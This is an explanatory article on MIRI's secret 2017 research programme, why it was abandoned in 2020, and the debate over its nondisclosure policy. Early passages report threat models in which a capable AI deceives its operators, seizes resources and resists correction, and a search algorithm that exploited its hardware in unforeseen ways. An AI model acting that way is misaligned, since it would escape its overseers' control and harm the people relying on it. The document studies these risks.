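# MIRI's 2020 strategy update: the research programme that failed and what followed

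## What was MIRI trying to do from 2017, and why did it keep the work private?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. In 2017 it began a largely private research programme to find a new technical basis for advanced AI, one that people could understand and direct more easily than the methods the rest of the field was using. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI's leaders reported that the effort had "largely failed".

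Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its builders intend. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives MIRI's case for worrying about the alignment of AGI. Nate Soares, later MIRI's executive director, and his colleague Benya Fallenstein argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A very capable system with an arbitrary goal would therefore have reason to take resources that people use, deceive its operators and resist correction.

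Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with existential risk and good reasoning, according to Malo Bourgon's January 2024 strategy post for MIRI. From 2013 it concentrated on mathematical research.

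### Agent foundations and deconfusion

MIRI calls that mathematical research "agent foundations". It is about how reasoning and goal-directed systems work in principle: how an agent can model a world that contains it, make decisions, reason about mathematics with limited computing time, and trust the conclusions of agents smarter than itself.

Soares and Fallenstein argued for starting on theory before anyone knows what an AGI will look like, because testing alone cannot justify confidence in a powerful system. They cited a search algorithm that was assigned to design an oscillator. It used the tracks of its circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers, a solution that a simulation would never have revealed. They also drew an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game, and in 1950 Claude Shannon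 described an ideal player that searches a tree of possible moves. A full search is infeasible, but the idea lets an engineer say what a practical chess program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein granted that application has come before theory in many fields, but argued that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people.

MIRI most often cited logical induction, a result about uncertainty about mathematical facts, as progress of this kind. Standard probability theory handles such uncertainty badly. If A implies B, its laws require that B be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum before doing any calculation. A sensible person who has not worked out the digit would give 7 a probability of about 10 per cent.

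Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, found an algorithm that behaves more like the sensible person. They treated each mathematical sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability as the price of that share. Their criterion is, roughly, that no trader who uses an efficient (polynomial-time) strategy and risks only a finite amount can make unlimited profits against those prices. Probabilities that meet this criterion become logically consistent in the limit and reflect many patterns long before proofs arrive. If late digits of π are hard to predict, for example, the probability of a 7 settles near 10 per cent. The algorithm is useless for engineering because it wastes computing resources and its guarantees hold only in the long run, and its inventors called it "ultimately impractical".

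MIRI judged its research by whether it reduced confusion, not by whether it was useful. Nate Soares (2018) called this aim "deconfusion" in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, the November 2018 post that set out the new programme. He meant making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but need not confuse a twenty-year-old student today, because Georg Cantor and others have since clarified the concept. Logical induction mattered to Soares because it gave MIRI a theory of how to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical facts, when a few years earlier nobody there could write one down.

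This is a respectable aim, but it makes progress hard to judge. Soares conceded that, for the time being, people had to judge the work's value mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. With logical induction, an outsider could at least read the paper and check the proofs.

### The new directions

MIRI's *New paper* announcement (2016) promised about half of its research time to a second agenda, closer to mainstream AI, on aligning machine-learning systems. The plan did not last. The researchers working on the agenda left on good terms for other projects, and MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) described the agenda's problems as important but "less obviously tractable" than its other work.

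By then senior staff had also come to think that AGI might arrive sooner. They pointed to the money and talent flowing into AI and to AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human Go players without, in their view, any large conceptual advance. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035, but research staff now thought an earlier arrival was more likely than they had before. The same post announced some "very preliminary and exploratory" new directions.

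Soares first described the ideas publicly in a 2018 post, which gave only their themes. They came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had started the predecessor of the work about three years earlier.

The most ambitious theme was to find entirely new low-level foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts a network's numbers step by step to reduce its error, and it works on a wide range of problems. MIRI wanted a replacement that worked just as broadly but was designed from the outset so that people could see what it was doing and direct it. The replacement did not have to match machine learning on speed or efficiency, and Soares warned that it would not be classifying images of cats any time soon.

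A related theme was to work out parts of cognition that could be "very transparent as cognition". MIRI wanted to do this without returning to the older style of AI, in which programmers write out symbols and rules by hand, and without ignoring the kind of processing that neural networks do, where no single piece corresponds to a concept. The remaining theme was to experiment with some alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had previously put into running code. Soares did not name these problems, but elsewhere in the post he mentioned questions that interested MIRI, such as whether one can place a loophole-free limit on how much optimization happens inside an optimizer.

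All this rested on the belief that systems made by gradient descent would be too opaque to align. Soares compared training to evolution, which selected genomes only for spreading their genes but produced humans who pursue other things, such as ice cream and video games, and who use birth control. Training a large system to achieve X might likewise produce a system that aims at something merely correlated with X. Its builders would have selected for good behaviour without knowing what aims lay behind it. He thought making current systems more robust would not help much, since an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque. Soares argued by analogy and offered no measurements from actual neural networks, and he said he was still confused about the question himself.

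This programme fits awkwardly with MIRI's forecasts. In 2017 MIRI had written that shorter timelines made it more likely that AGI would resemble present-day machine learning, which is a reason to study machine learning. MIRI explained the link in its year-end fundraising post, MIRI (2017), by reasoning backwards from a good future. To reach one, it argued, someone has to build an aligned AGI with the bare minimum of abilities needed to end the period of acute danger. That project needs a lead over its rivals and a thorough understanding of how its system divides up and solves problems. MIRI expected that most approaches to AGI could not be aligned afterwards without delays of several years, so leading developers would have to choose an approach that was easy to align from the start, and MIRI's research was meant to help them choose. The plan depended on other people as well as on MIRI's own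 success, and MIRI said at the time that no existing project met all its conditions. Soares did leave another route open in 2018, suggesting that better concepts might make alignment possible even if the path to AGI still ran through descendants of gradient descent.

MIRI said a little more about its methods. Staff built software to test their intuitions, along with the infrastructure to do so quickly and repeatedly. They wrote much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers. They thought about the code in terms of type theory, a branch of logic that classifies expressions and the ways they may combine. Before anyone runs a program, a type-checker can reject it if its parts do not fit together. Researchers therefore got clear answers to some questions, such as whether the code type-checked or whether there was a proof, but these answers do not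 establish that the concepts are the right ones for alignment.

The method also changed whom MIRI could hire. Agent foundations had needed an unusual sort of mathematician with particular research taste. MIRI could use strong software engineers for the new work, and Soares wanted people at the level of a high-end Google programmer, with no doctorate or background in machine learning required. He did report one concrete by-product, a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which he found while working mainly on the new research. This older MIRI puzzle concerns how an agent can justify trusting successors that reason as it does. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually".

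### The case for keeping it private

MIRI began holding back more of its results in early 2017, at first provisionally, until at least late that year. In November 2018 it made this a policy, called "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. AI researchers routinely post papers online before peer review, so the policy was unusual enough to make the news. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called it the most extreme reaction the outlet had yet seen to worries about openness in dangerous research.

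The best-known reason for the policy is that safety research might speed up AI itself. Soares explained the difficulty with two examples from mathematics. One is interval arithmetic, which keeps track of the rounding errors that can build up in a computer's calculations. It represents each quantity by a lower and an upper bound, so a square-root operation takes in two bounds and returns two bounds. This guarantees a limit on the size of the error but doesn't make the calculation any faster. Soares thought that if MIRI's discoveries turned out to be like this, it should publish them as widely as possible.

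Probability theory was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though it does not by itself let anyone classify a photograph of a cat, and an engineer can build an image classifier while hardly thinking about it. A successful theory of alignable optimization might have a similar effect years later, by routes nobody could foresee when the idea was new. Because publication is hard to undo, Soares favoured delaying it, possibly for a very long time. He noted that the worry mattered less if AGI was close, because MIRI's ideas would then have no time to influence the field. But his colleagues disagreed about timelines, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short.

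The contrast shows how harm could happen, but not how likely it was. Soares said he was describing his beliefs without trying to prove them to a sceptic.

Another reason for privacy was that researchers tended to avoid even thinking of ideas that might be dangerous to share. MIRI had tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a long process, and people, including Soares, reported thinking more freely there. These were impressions from people who already favoured the approach, though that is probably the only evidence one could expect.

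He also thought that publishing early work would do little good. Michael Faraday recorded his understanding of electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell later put it into a few equations. He thought MIRI was at Faraday's stage, so outsiders could wait for the equivalent of Maxwell's equations, and explaining the work sooner would take time away from research. This was a change of mind, or at least of emphasis, since MIRI's 2017 strategy post, which had said that writing up results would often be worth the researchers' time.

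The policy had exceptions. MIRI still published some agent-foundations work, and Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019 to work on a different approach to alignment, announced in Hubinger (2019), *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, that his research would stay public by default, with MIRI's agreement. MIRI published almost nothing about the 2017 programme.

Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and it would do less to help people elsewhere working on the same problems. Visitors and remote scholars would give it less scientific feedback, donors would have less information, and secrecy would create social and logistical burdens. He planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment, and he was not very worried that others would make slower progress. He wrote that MIRI would probably bear the remaining drawbacks in full.

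Those remaining drawbacks included the loss of outside feedback, which is a serious loss for research like this. If a group judges its progress mainly by whether its members feel less confused, it especially needs outsiders who can tell them when they are wrong about this. Soares nevertheless predicted that the policy would make the research significantly faster overall.

### Expectations and growth, 2018–2019

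MIRI's leaders were hopeful but did not promise success. The 2017 fundraising post reminded donors that in an experiment most things people try don't work, and Soares called the programme "blue sky" research. But he also wrote that, having watched the work develop, none of them expected it "to die soon". Some colleagues hoped it might eventually open a way to attack every basic problem in aligning an AGI for limited tasks. Soares thought it "very possible" that, with the right hires, MIRI could clear up enough of the fundamental confusion before anyone built AGI.

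MIRI had the money to act on this. It raised $5.85 million in 2017, more than two and a half times the previous year's total, with about 42 per cent coming in cryptocurrency during that year's boom. The year-end campaign brought in $2,504,625 from 358 donors, according to MIRI's 2017 fundraiser page. MIRI aimed to hire around ten research staff, mostly software engineers, in two years. It had hired only two by the time of its next annual fundraising post (MIRI, 2018), which also announced that Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell programmer, had joined. By December 2019 the research team had grown by eight, and a ninth recruit, due in February, would bring it to 20. Spending rose well beyond MIRI's forecasts.

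| Year | MIRI's forecast | Approximate spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1–2.5 million | $2.1 million |
| 2018 | $2.8 million | $3.5 million |
| 2019 | $3.5 million, later $4.8 million | $6 million |

The later forecast for 2019 left out the cost of moving to new offices, so the gap in that row may make the spending look more unexpected than it was. Even so, MIRI was spending nearly three times as much as it had two years before.

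In MIRI (2019), the December 2019 fundraising post, Soares reported that research progress had been "slower than expected", though it seemed steady to him and he felt less confused each week. He and his colleagues would study an obstacle for hours, realise that they had been thinking about it wrongly, and come away with a simpler framework. Sometimes they would find that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. But he had expected more exciting results by then, and was disappointed by how much time had gone into clearing up his own confusion and strengthening his frameworks.

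This is hard to interpret from outside. Soares pointed out that gaps of several years between large results are common in basic research. A programme could well look like this from within whether it was productive or just kept tidying its own concepts without getting closer to alignment. Soares believed MIRI was on a productive track and expected results on the core obstacles "reasonably soon". The institute planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

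## What did the December 2020 update say, and does its reasoning hold?

A year later the optimism had gone. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, reported "limited progress" on the 2017 programme in the strategy update of 21 December (MIRI, 2020). He quoted Soares, who wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

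The update's claim is narrower than the word "failed" suggests. Soares and Yudkowsky had decided how to spend their own time. Soares reported no proof that the approach was impossible and no decisive experiment, and he and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the underlying theory. Bourgon did not report the view of Fallenstein, who had started the work's predecessor. MIRI said more mildly in its newsletter that it had made less concrete progress than expected and was "scaling back".

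### What changed at MIRI

Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from work that particularly suited them. Others tried to rescue the programme by looking for mistakes in how MIRI had gone about it, while a third group turned to new experiments. Bourgon didn't say how many people were in each group, but he noted that the rescue attempts took time away from the search for something better.

MIRI had no new plan. Bourgon listed three possible futures, which could overlap:

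- MIRI might become a home for several different approaches, whose researchers would exchange ideas.
- It might explore for a while and then commit to one entirely new approach.
- It might carry insights from the 2017 programme into later plans in another form.

All of these are technical research rather than policy work or public communication, and none involves joining the approaches that were popular elsewhere. MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, even after losing faith in their own work. Hubinger had spent much of 2020 writing a comparison of 11 leading proposals for building safe AI with methods close to existing ones, so at least one MIRI researcher knew the alternatives well. But Bourgon did not explain what the leaders thought was wrong with the proposals they had seen.

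A lack of money does not explain the retreat. MIRI had received $4.38 million that year from the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors. The fund's latest award was $563,000. MIRI called its funding situation "good" and held no formal winter fundraiser, preferring to make its case to donors once it had firmer plans.

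MIRI expected to have spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, against a central forecast of $6.8 million. Most of the difference came from relocating staff and taking precautions against COVID-19. For 2021, Bourgon estimated between $6 million and $7.5 million. In MIRI (2019), he had expected spending to rise with the number of researchers, so a flat budget suggests that MIRI had at least suspended its plan to keep growing.

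The pandemic also changed how people worked. In March 2020 MIRI moved most of its operations to more rural areas, where many researchers lived and worked together in quarantine groups. Bourgon reported that research and coordination felt faster. People got feedback sooner, put more effort into experiments that could settle important disagreements, and changed course more often. The biggest change of course was the move away from the 2017 programme. Staff liked the arrangement enough that MIRI was considering leaving Berkeley, partly in the hope of working every day with something like the intensity of a small research retreat.

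It is hard to know how much credit the new set-up deserves. Faster feedback helps people abandon a bad project sooner. But a small group living together in isolation could also talk itself out of a good project, and the two might feel much the same to its members.

### The public work

MIRI named two pieces of public research as its most interesting of the year, but warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole. Both pieces came from other lines of research that MIRI ran alongside the 2017 programme.

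One was Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames. Standard models of an agent assume that it is separate from its environment and that information and actions pass between them through a fixed channel. In *Cartesian Frames* (2021), Garrabrant treats any such division as one of many ways to divide the same situation into agent and environment. A frame can be pictured as a table in which the rows are the acts open to the agent, the columns are the ways the environment could be, and each cell holds the world that results from that pair.

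Mathematical relations between these tables then define precisely what it means for one agent to be part of another. For example, a company's sales department can be a subagent of the company, and a personal assistant can be a subagent of both without being a subagent of the finance department.

The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner divides its confidence among a list of hypotheses and adjusts it as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees that this works assume that one of the hypotheses is true. An agent smaller than the world it lives in generally cannot hold a complete description of that world, so the assumption fails.

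Kosoy and Appel define a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it might specify that every second coin toss comes up heads without specifying the others. The agent judges each plan by its worst expected result across the set.

This research continued long after the 2017 programme. Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) lists MIRI among its funders, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the theory to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

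### Three explanations for the failure

Soares did not know why the programme had failed. He suggested that MIRI might have carried it out badly, that the domain might be inherently difficult, or that the underlying theory might be flawed, explanations that would have very different consequences.

If MIRI carried out the work badly, another team might succeed with the same ideas, and the rescue attempts made sense. The failure would then be evidence about MIRI's hiring, tools or management, and also about its secrecy if keeping the work private had deprived researchers of corrections they needed. Soares did not say which mistakes he had in mind.

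If the theory was flawed, how much the programme's failure matters depends on which part was wrong. If no method can be both as broadly useful as gradient descent and much easier to understand, this approach to alignment cannot work, though others may. If MIRI was wrong to think that systems made by gradient descent would be too opaque to align, the programme was unnecessary and its failure matters much less.

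Only a hard domain would be direct evidence that alignment in general is hard. But it isn't clear whether Soares meant "the domain" to be alignment as a whole or the narrower task of finding new foundations for AI without gradient descent. The narrower task would be extremely ambitious even for someone with no interest in safety.

More than one of these explanations could be true. It would be easier to tell them apart if a second competent team had got stuck in the same place, or if there were a technical account of which assumption failed, but MIRI published no such account.

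How much the failure should change anyone's mind also depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two people both start with a 50 per cent probability that alignment is very hard, and both give the programme a 5 per cent chance of success in that case. If alignment is more manageable, an outsider who knows that most ambitious research fails gives the programme a 20 per cent chance, while an insider who is excited about the work gives it 50 per cent. After the failure, the outsider's probability that alignment is very hard rises only to about 54 per cent, while the insider's rises to about 66 per cent.

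MIRI's leaders were closer to the insider, since Soares was still predicting exciting results a year before the update. It makes sense that they took the failure harder than an outsider should. Their disappointment is therefore weak evidence for people who never shared their hopes.

### The deadline argument

Soares gave slowness as part of the reason for losing hope. His argument goes roughly like this:

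1. Alignment research of this kind helps only if researchers finish it in time for the builders of the first AGI to use it.
2. At its current pace, the programme would probably finish too late.
3. It would therefore probably not help, even if its theory was right.
4. MIRI's researchers have limited time, so they should move to a project with a better chance of finishing.

An example, again with invented numbers, shows how strong this can be. Suppose the programme needs ten advances and makes one every two years, so it will take twenty years. Suppose also that there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI takes longer than that, and that the finished theory would have a 20 per cent chance of solving the problem. The programme's overall chance of success is then 30 per cent of 20 per cent, or 6 per cent.

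Now suppose MIRI had originally expected one advance a year, and thought there was a 60 per cent chance that AGI would take longer than ten years. Its original estimate of success would have been 12 per cent. The slower pace halves the programme's value, even though no one has found a fault in the theory.

In its 2018 Update, MIRI argued that good engineers could by then turn their hours into research progress, and its research team doubled between the end of 2017 and the end of 2019. But in the same post, Soares wrote that naming the alignment problem precisely would probably be a "serial challenge", because some confusions cannot be cleared up until others have been. Adding people does little to speed up work that has to happen in sequence, so MIRI had a particular reason to worry if progress was still slow with twice the staff, since further hiring was unlikely to fix it.

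But three years is a short period from which to estimate the pace of basic research. Soares made a similar point in 2019, adding that researchers on the right track should sometimes see sudden runs of rapid progress. If this is right, we should be cautious about assuming one advance every two years for the next twenty.

The deadline is also uncertain, so it lowers the expected value of long projects without ruling them out. The philosopher Toby Ord applies this reasoning to his own plans in *Broad Timelines*. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact and that there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80 per cent of its value. A twenty-year programme loses far more, but it can still be worth pursuing if the payoff is large and little else looks promising.

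Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds that planners should weight the probability of each AGI arrival date by how much good their strategy could do if AGI came then. For the 2017 programme, nearly all the benefit would come from scenarios where AGI arrived late.

A more recent objection is that human researchers may not have to finish the work. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) argues that AIs could take over an incomplete research agenda and finish it quickly, so partial progress on slow theoretical work remains valuable even if AGI is close. He mentions agent foundations as a case where this seems especially relevant.

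One commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, replied that short timelines still reduce the value of such research by perhaps a factor of ten, since people could spend the same hours on governance or on safety work for existing systems. He also worried that a flawed agenda might mislead the AI researchers. Others doubted that anyone could trust an AI with the job before solving alignment, which is close to MIRI's own reasons for wanting new foundations. Nesov's argument is also weaker for the 2017 programme than for public theory, because only people with access to MIRI's private notes could hand them over.

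### Was there anything better to switch to?

The final step of the argument is the hardest to defend. Dropping a slow project helps only if a better one exists or someone can find one, and MIRI had nothing ready to replace the programme. Its leaders also thought poorly of most other proposals, which lowers the expected value of switching.

In the example above, suppose MIRI stops and spends two years looking for a new approach. If it finds one, the work takes another ten years, and there is a 50 per cent chance that AGI takes longer than those twelve years to arrive. Given enough time, the new approach has the same one-in-five chance of solving the problem as the old one, so finding it would give MIRI a 10 per cent chance of success, compared with 6 per cent under the old programme. Switching therefore improves MIRI's chances only if the search is more than 60 per cent likely to find something,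 which is a demanding requirement when the searchers reject most of the ideas already available.

The result is very different if MIRI had lost most of its confidence in the old theory. If it thought the finished theory had only a one-in-fifty chance of solving the problem, the old programme's overall chance falls to 0.6 per cent, and searching for a replacement is worthwhile even with a 6 per cent chance of finding one.

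Whether the decision was right depends mainly on how much hope was left, and slow progress alone doesn't show that. Soares said he had some hope in the theory, but he gave no figure and did not explain what had weakened it apart from the pace. The decision may well have been right, but he didn't publish enough for anyone else to check it. MIRI did at least avoid an all-or-nothing choice by letting some researchers continue with the rescue attempts.

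### How the sense of urgency looks in late 2026

Soares gave no date for AGI in the update. At the pace in the example, the programme would have finished around the end of 2040. We can compare that date with current AGI forecasts to get some idea of whether it would have been soon enough.

The earliest dates come from people who work closely on AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues brought their forecasts forward in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has shortened his estimate too. A panel of experts surveyed in April and May for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a much later estimate. Ord's estimate is in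 between. These forecasters are predicting different things, so their dates are not directly comparable.

| Forecast | What it refers to | Expected date | Would work finished in 2040 be in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI | Probably 2027 | Very unlikely |
| Hassabis, reported by Kanchwala | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | About 2028 or 2029 | Very unlikely |
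| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years | Somewhat unlikely |
| Forecasting Research Institute expert panel | Affordable commercial AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80 per cent chance before 2100, and if so a median of 2050 | Probably |

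The expert panel is the main evidence against MIRI's urgency. The median expert on the panel gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2039. Multiplying these gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, so a programme that finished around then would probably have been in time.

The panel deserves less weight for several reasons. Its definition of AGI is strict, and it forecast when most panellists would agree that AGI existed, which could be some time after AI became dangerous. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that experts had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting geopolitical events, had done worse. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

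Overall, the forecasts favour MIRI. Its urgency was also less common in 2020 than it is now. Ord reproduces a chart showing that, over five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the time until AGI fell from about fifty years to about five.

But an early AGI would also leave little time for the replacement. If AGI arrives in 2028, a project that MIRI began looking for in 2021 would have about seven years to go from nothing to a method developers could use. The method would have to be ready even sooner, because MIRI thought developers had to choose an easily aligned approach well before they finished building AGI.

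## How did outsiders judge the update and the secrecy behind it?

People outside MIRI had to judge the 2017 programme without seeing any of it. The fullest record of one outsider's attempt is a series of annual reviews by a writer known as Larks, who compared AI safety charities for potential donors. Larks weighed each group's research output against its budget, which is hard to do when most of the output is private.

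### Funding research that nobody could see

In his 2019 review, Larks accepted much of MIRI's case for privacy. He didn't want donors to push researchers into publishing too early, and he thought careful people might otherwise avoid risky subjects altogether. He reasoned that if saving the world required secret research, someone would have to do it, and he could not name anyone much better suited than MIRI.

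But Larks did not think donors could fund a group just because it said it was doing good things. A group might publish nothing because it had produced nothing publishable, because its members enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because it wanted to hide something bad it was doing. MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, but he thought this suggested only that they believed in the work. He wrote that history has plenty of "talented reclusive teams spending years working on pointless stuff". He also worried that hiding the best research would make the whole field look unproductive to people thinking of joining it.

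Larks saw one sign that isolation was already doing harm. Two academic philosophers had criticised functional decision theory, MIRI's account of how a rational agent should choose. He thought their criticisms were mostly mistaken, but they persuaded him that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood the academic work they disputed. He guessed that secrecy had made this worse. In its defence, MIRI pointed out that *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, had recently accepted one of its papers on decision theory. All of this concerned public work, so it is only indirect evidence about the private programme.

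Ben Pace, who worked on the discussion forum LessWrong, wrote a long reply. He thought nondisclosure was bad for recruitment and public debate, but he was not worried that MIRI would abuse it. He had supported MIRI because he trusted its leaders' thinking, and had never relied on other experts to check the research. Most of academia and industry had ignored MIRI's work even when it was public. The few outsiders who engaged with it, such as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, mostly said that they didn't see why it would succeed. Pace doubted that they could have shown that the new work was bound to fail, so he thought MIRI had lost little useful criticism by keeping it secret.

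The same discussion includes a good counterexample. Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of MIRI's research until the logical induction paper appeared, and then made a substantial grant because it liked the paper. Pace agreed that this had happened, although the funder's opinion had not much affected his own. The 2017 programme could not change a major funder's mind in this way while it stayed private.

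Larks and Pace also disagreed about how to read MIRI's 2019 admission that progress had been slower than expected. Larks gave it little weight because he thought such reports mostly reflect how optimistic or "salesy" an organisation is. Pace found a somewhat negative report more believable than a glowing one, and he relied on these reports to avoid suddenly learning that MIRI had spent years coming to see its research as doomed. Pace was right, because the admission was an early warning and anyone who took it seriously would have been less surprised a year later.

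Another commenter, whose research MIRI funded, suggested judging an organisation by its public output, whether or not it also did private work. On this view, private research is like management overhead, which donors would rather not fund but which need not disqualify a charity. Larks eventually did something close to this.

### How readers took the news

Larks saw the update after publishing his 2020 review and added a short note on 25 December. He wrote that it was unclear how much MIRI would disclose about its next directions and that he hadn't yet had time to take in the news.

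MIRI had said only that some of the affected staff were departing, but Larks reported in the 2021 review that most of the engineers had left. He wrote that the failure did not significantly change his opinion of MIRI, because he had never given the secret research much credit.

This is consistent, because a donor who counts a project as worth almost nothing has almost no reason to change his opinion when it fails. But Larks had never been able to assess the programme, so his steady opinion is little evidence of whether it had been a good bet. The update also did not confirm his darker suspicions, since a group that was hiding misconduct or determined to fool itself would be unlikely to announce that its main project had largely failed.

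Some readers misunderstood what had failed. In a December note, Larks described the abandoned work as "fundamental agent foundation 'deconfusion'", which conflates the 2017 programme with MIRI's older mathematical research. In a separate online discussion, someone wrote that MIRI was giving up on its current approach to agent foundations. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI was still pursuing agent foundations and was scaling back only the directions it had begun in 2017. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) supports the correction, since it refers specifically to the research described in the 2018 post.

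The two disagreed partly because they used the term differently. The person who made the claim meant any research into what agency fundamentally is, which arguably includes the 2017 programme. The MIRI employee meant only the original mathematical agenda and its later extension, "embedded agency", which added the problem of keeping an agent's own components from working against it.

Secrecy made it easier for outsiders to confuse the old research programme with the new one. Soares had used "deconfusion" to describe both. Most of MIRI's other research was also private, so outsiders had few concrete results to help them tell the programmes apart.

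The failure of the 2017 programme is weak evidence about whether the older theory is sound, and work on that theory went on producing results. In 2021 Garrabrant published a method for inferring which events come before others, based on the ways a set of possibilities can be broken down into factors. It is an alternative to the causal diagrams researchers usually use. Larks called the paper excellent in the same review that reported the end of the 2017 programme.

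### Secrecy between colleagues

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, so she saw only the beginning of the programme. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (October 2021), she described how the institute had changed. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected organisation that runs workshops.) Many of her colleagues moved to secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about the projects.

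She wrote that researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, since someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that they were on one. They were supposed to go to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects. She also reported pressure not to publish a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that open discussion might bring it sooner.

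Taylor went further that December in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), writing that people at MIRI had encouraged her to think hard about the harm that publishing could do, but not about the harm of concealment. She thought the institute was putting secrecy ahead of research progress at a decent pace, which would be a losing strategy for a group that needed safety research to advance faster than dangerous AI.

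She also argued that the secrecy kept donors and staff from judging whether it was justified. MIRI withheld the information they needed to assess its claims because it considered that information dangerous, and it also withheld what they needed to assess the danger. This is largely right about outsiders, who could read the general reasons for the policy that Soares published in 2018 but could not check whether those reasons applied to the actual research.

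Soares disputed much of her account. In the *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* discussion under Taylor's December post, he wrote that many of her claims seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". As he remembered it, some researchers had wanted to do closed research, and there were long arguments about what exactly should be private, such as whether a project could keep its list of participants secret or only its results. He said he had wanted everyone to get back to the research, and had told them something like "come to me if you're having trouble".

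Taylor replied that she specifically remembered hearing people above her announce the rule at a meeting. She had complained about it, and thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards. She acknowledged that not everyone remembered the rule, but said Yudkowsky had not denied its existence when they spoke about it. A member of MIRI's non-technical staff attacked her post as misleading, but he had not worked there at the same time as her, so he could not settle the matter. Both sides agree that MIRI's researchers kept some of their work from each other, but disagree about who wanted this and how strict it was.

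Other commenters argued about whether such a rule could make sense. Military and intelligence organisations routinely share information only with people who need it, because this limits the damage from any one leak. But one commenter thought that a small group hoping to outthink the rest of the world needed its members to talk freely. Taylor objected that the rule hid only who was working on secret projects, and that knowing this would hardly help anyone build AI. MIRI could have let people say that they were on a secret project without saying which one. This seems a strong objection to the rule as she described it, though it has no bearing on whether MIRI should have published its results.

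Taylor also said that MIRI had produced many fewer good publications since 2017, and that she did not believe its private research was as good as its earlier public work. She acknowledged that her own disillusionment might be exaggerating the change. Another commenter shared her sense that "something important got lost" at MIRI around then. But a policy of not publishing reduces publications whatever the quality of the research, so the drop is weak evidence of that quality.

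### Did secrecy hurt the research?

The failure counts most directly against Soares's 2018 prediction that nondisclosure would speed up the research, since he gave up on the programme partly because it was too slow. But we don't know how an open version would have gone. Most ambitious research fails whether or not it is public, so one failed private project is weak evidence that privacy was to blame.

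MIRI expected to lose some outside feedback, and this loss is the most plausible way secrecy could have damaged its work. Critics of secret research, drawing on the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, add that secrecy makes internal disputes harder to resolve, because neither side can easily call in an outside expert. That could matter a great deal to a team trying to decide whether its basic theory was wrong.

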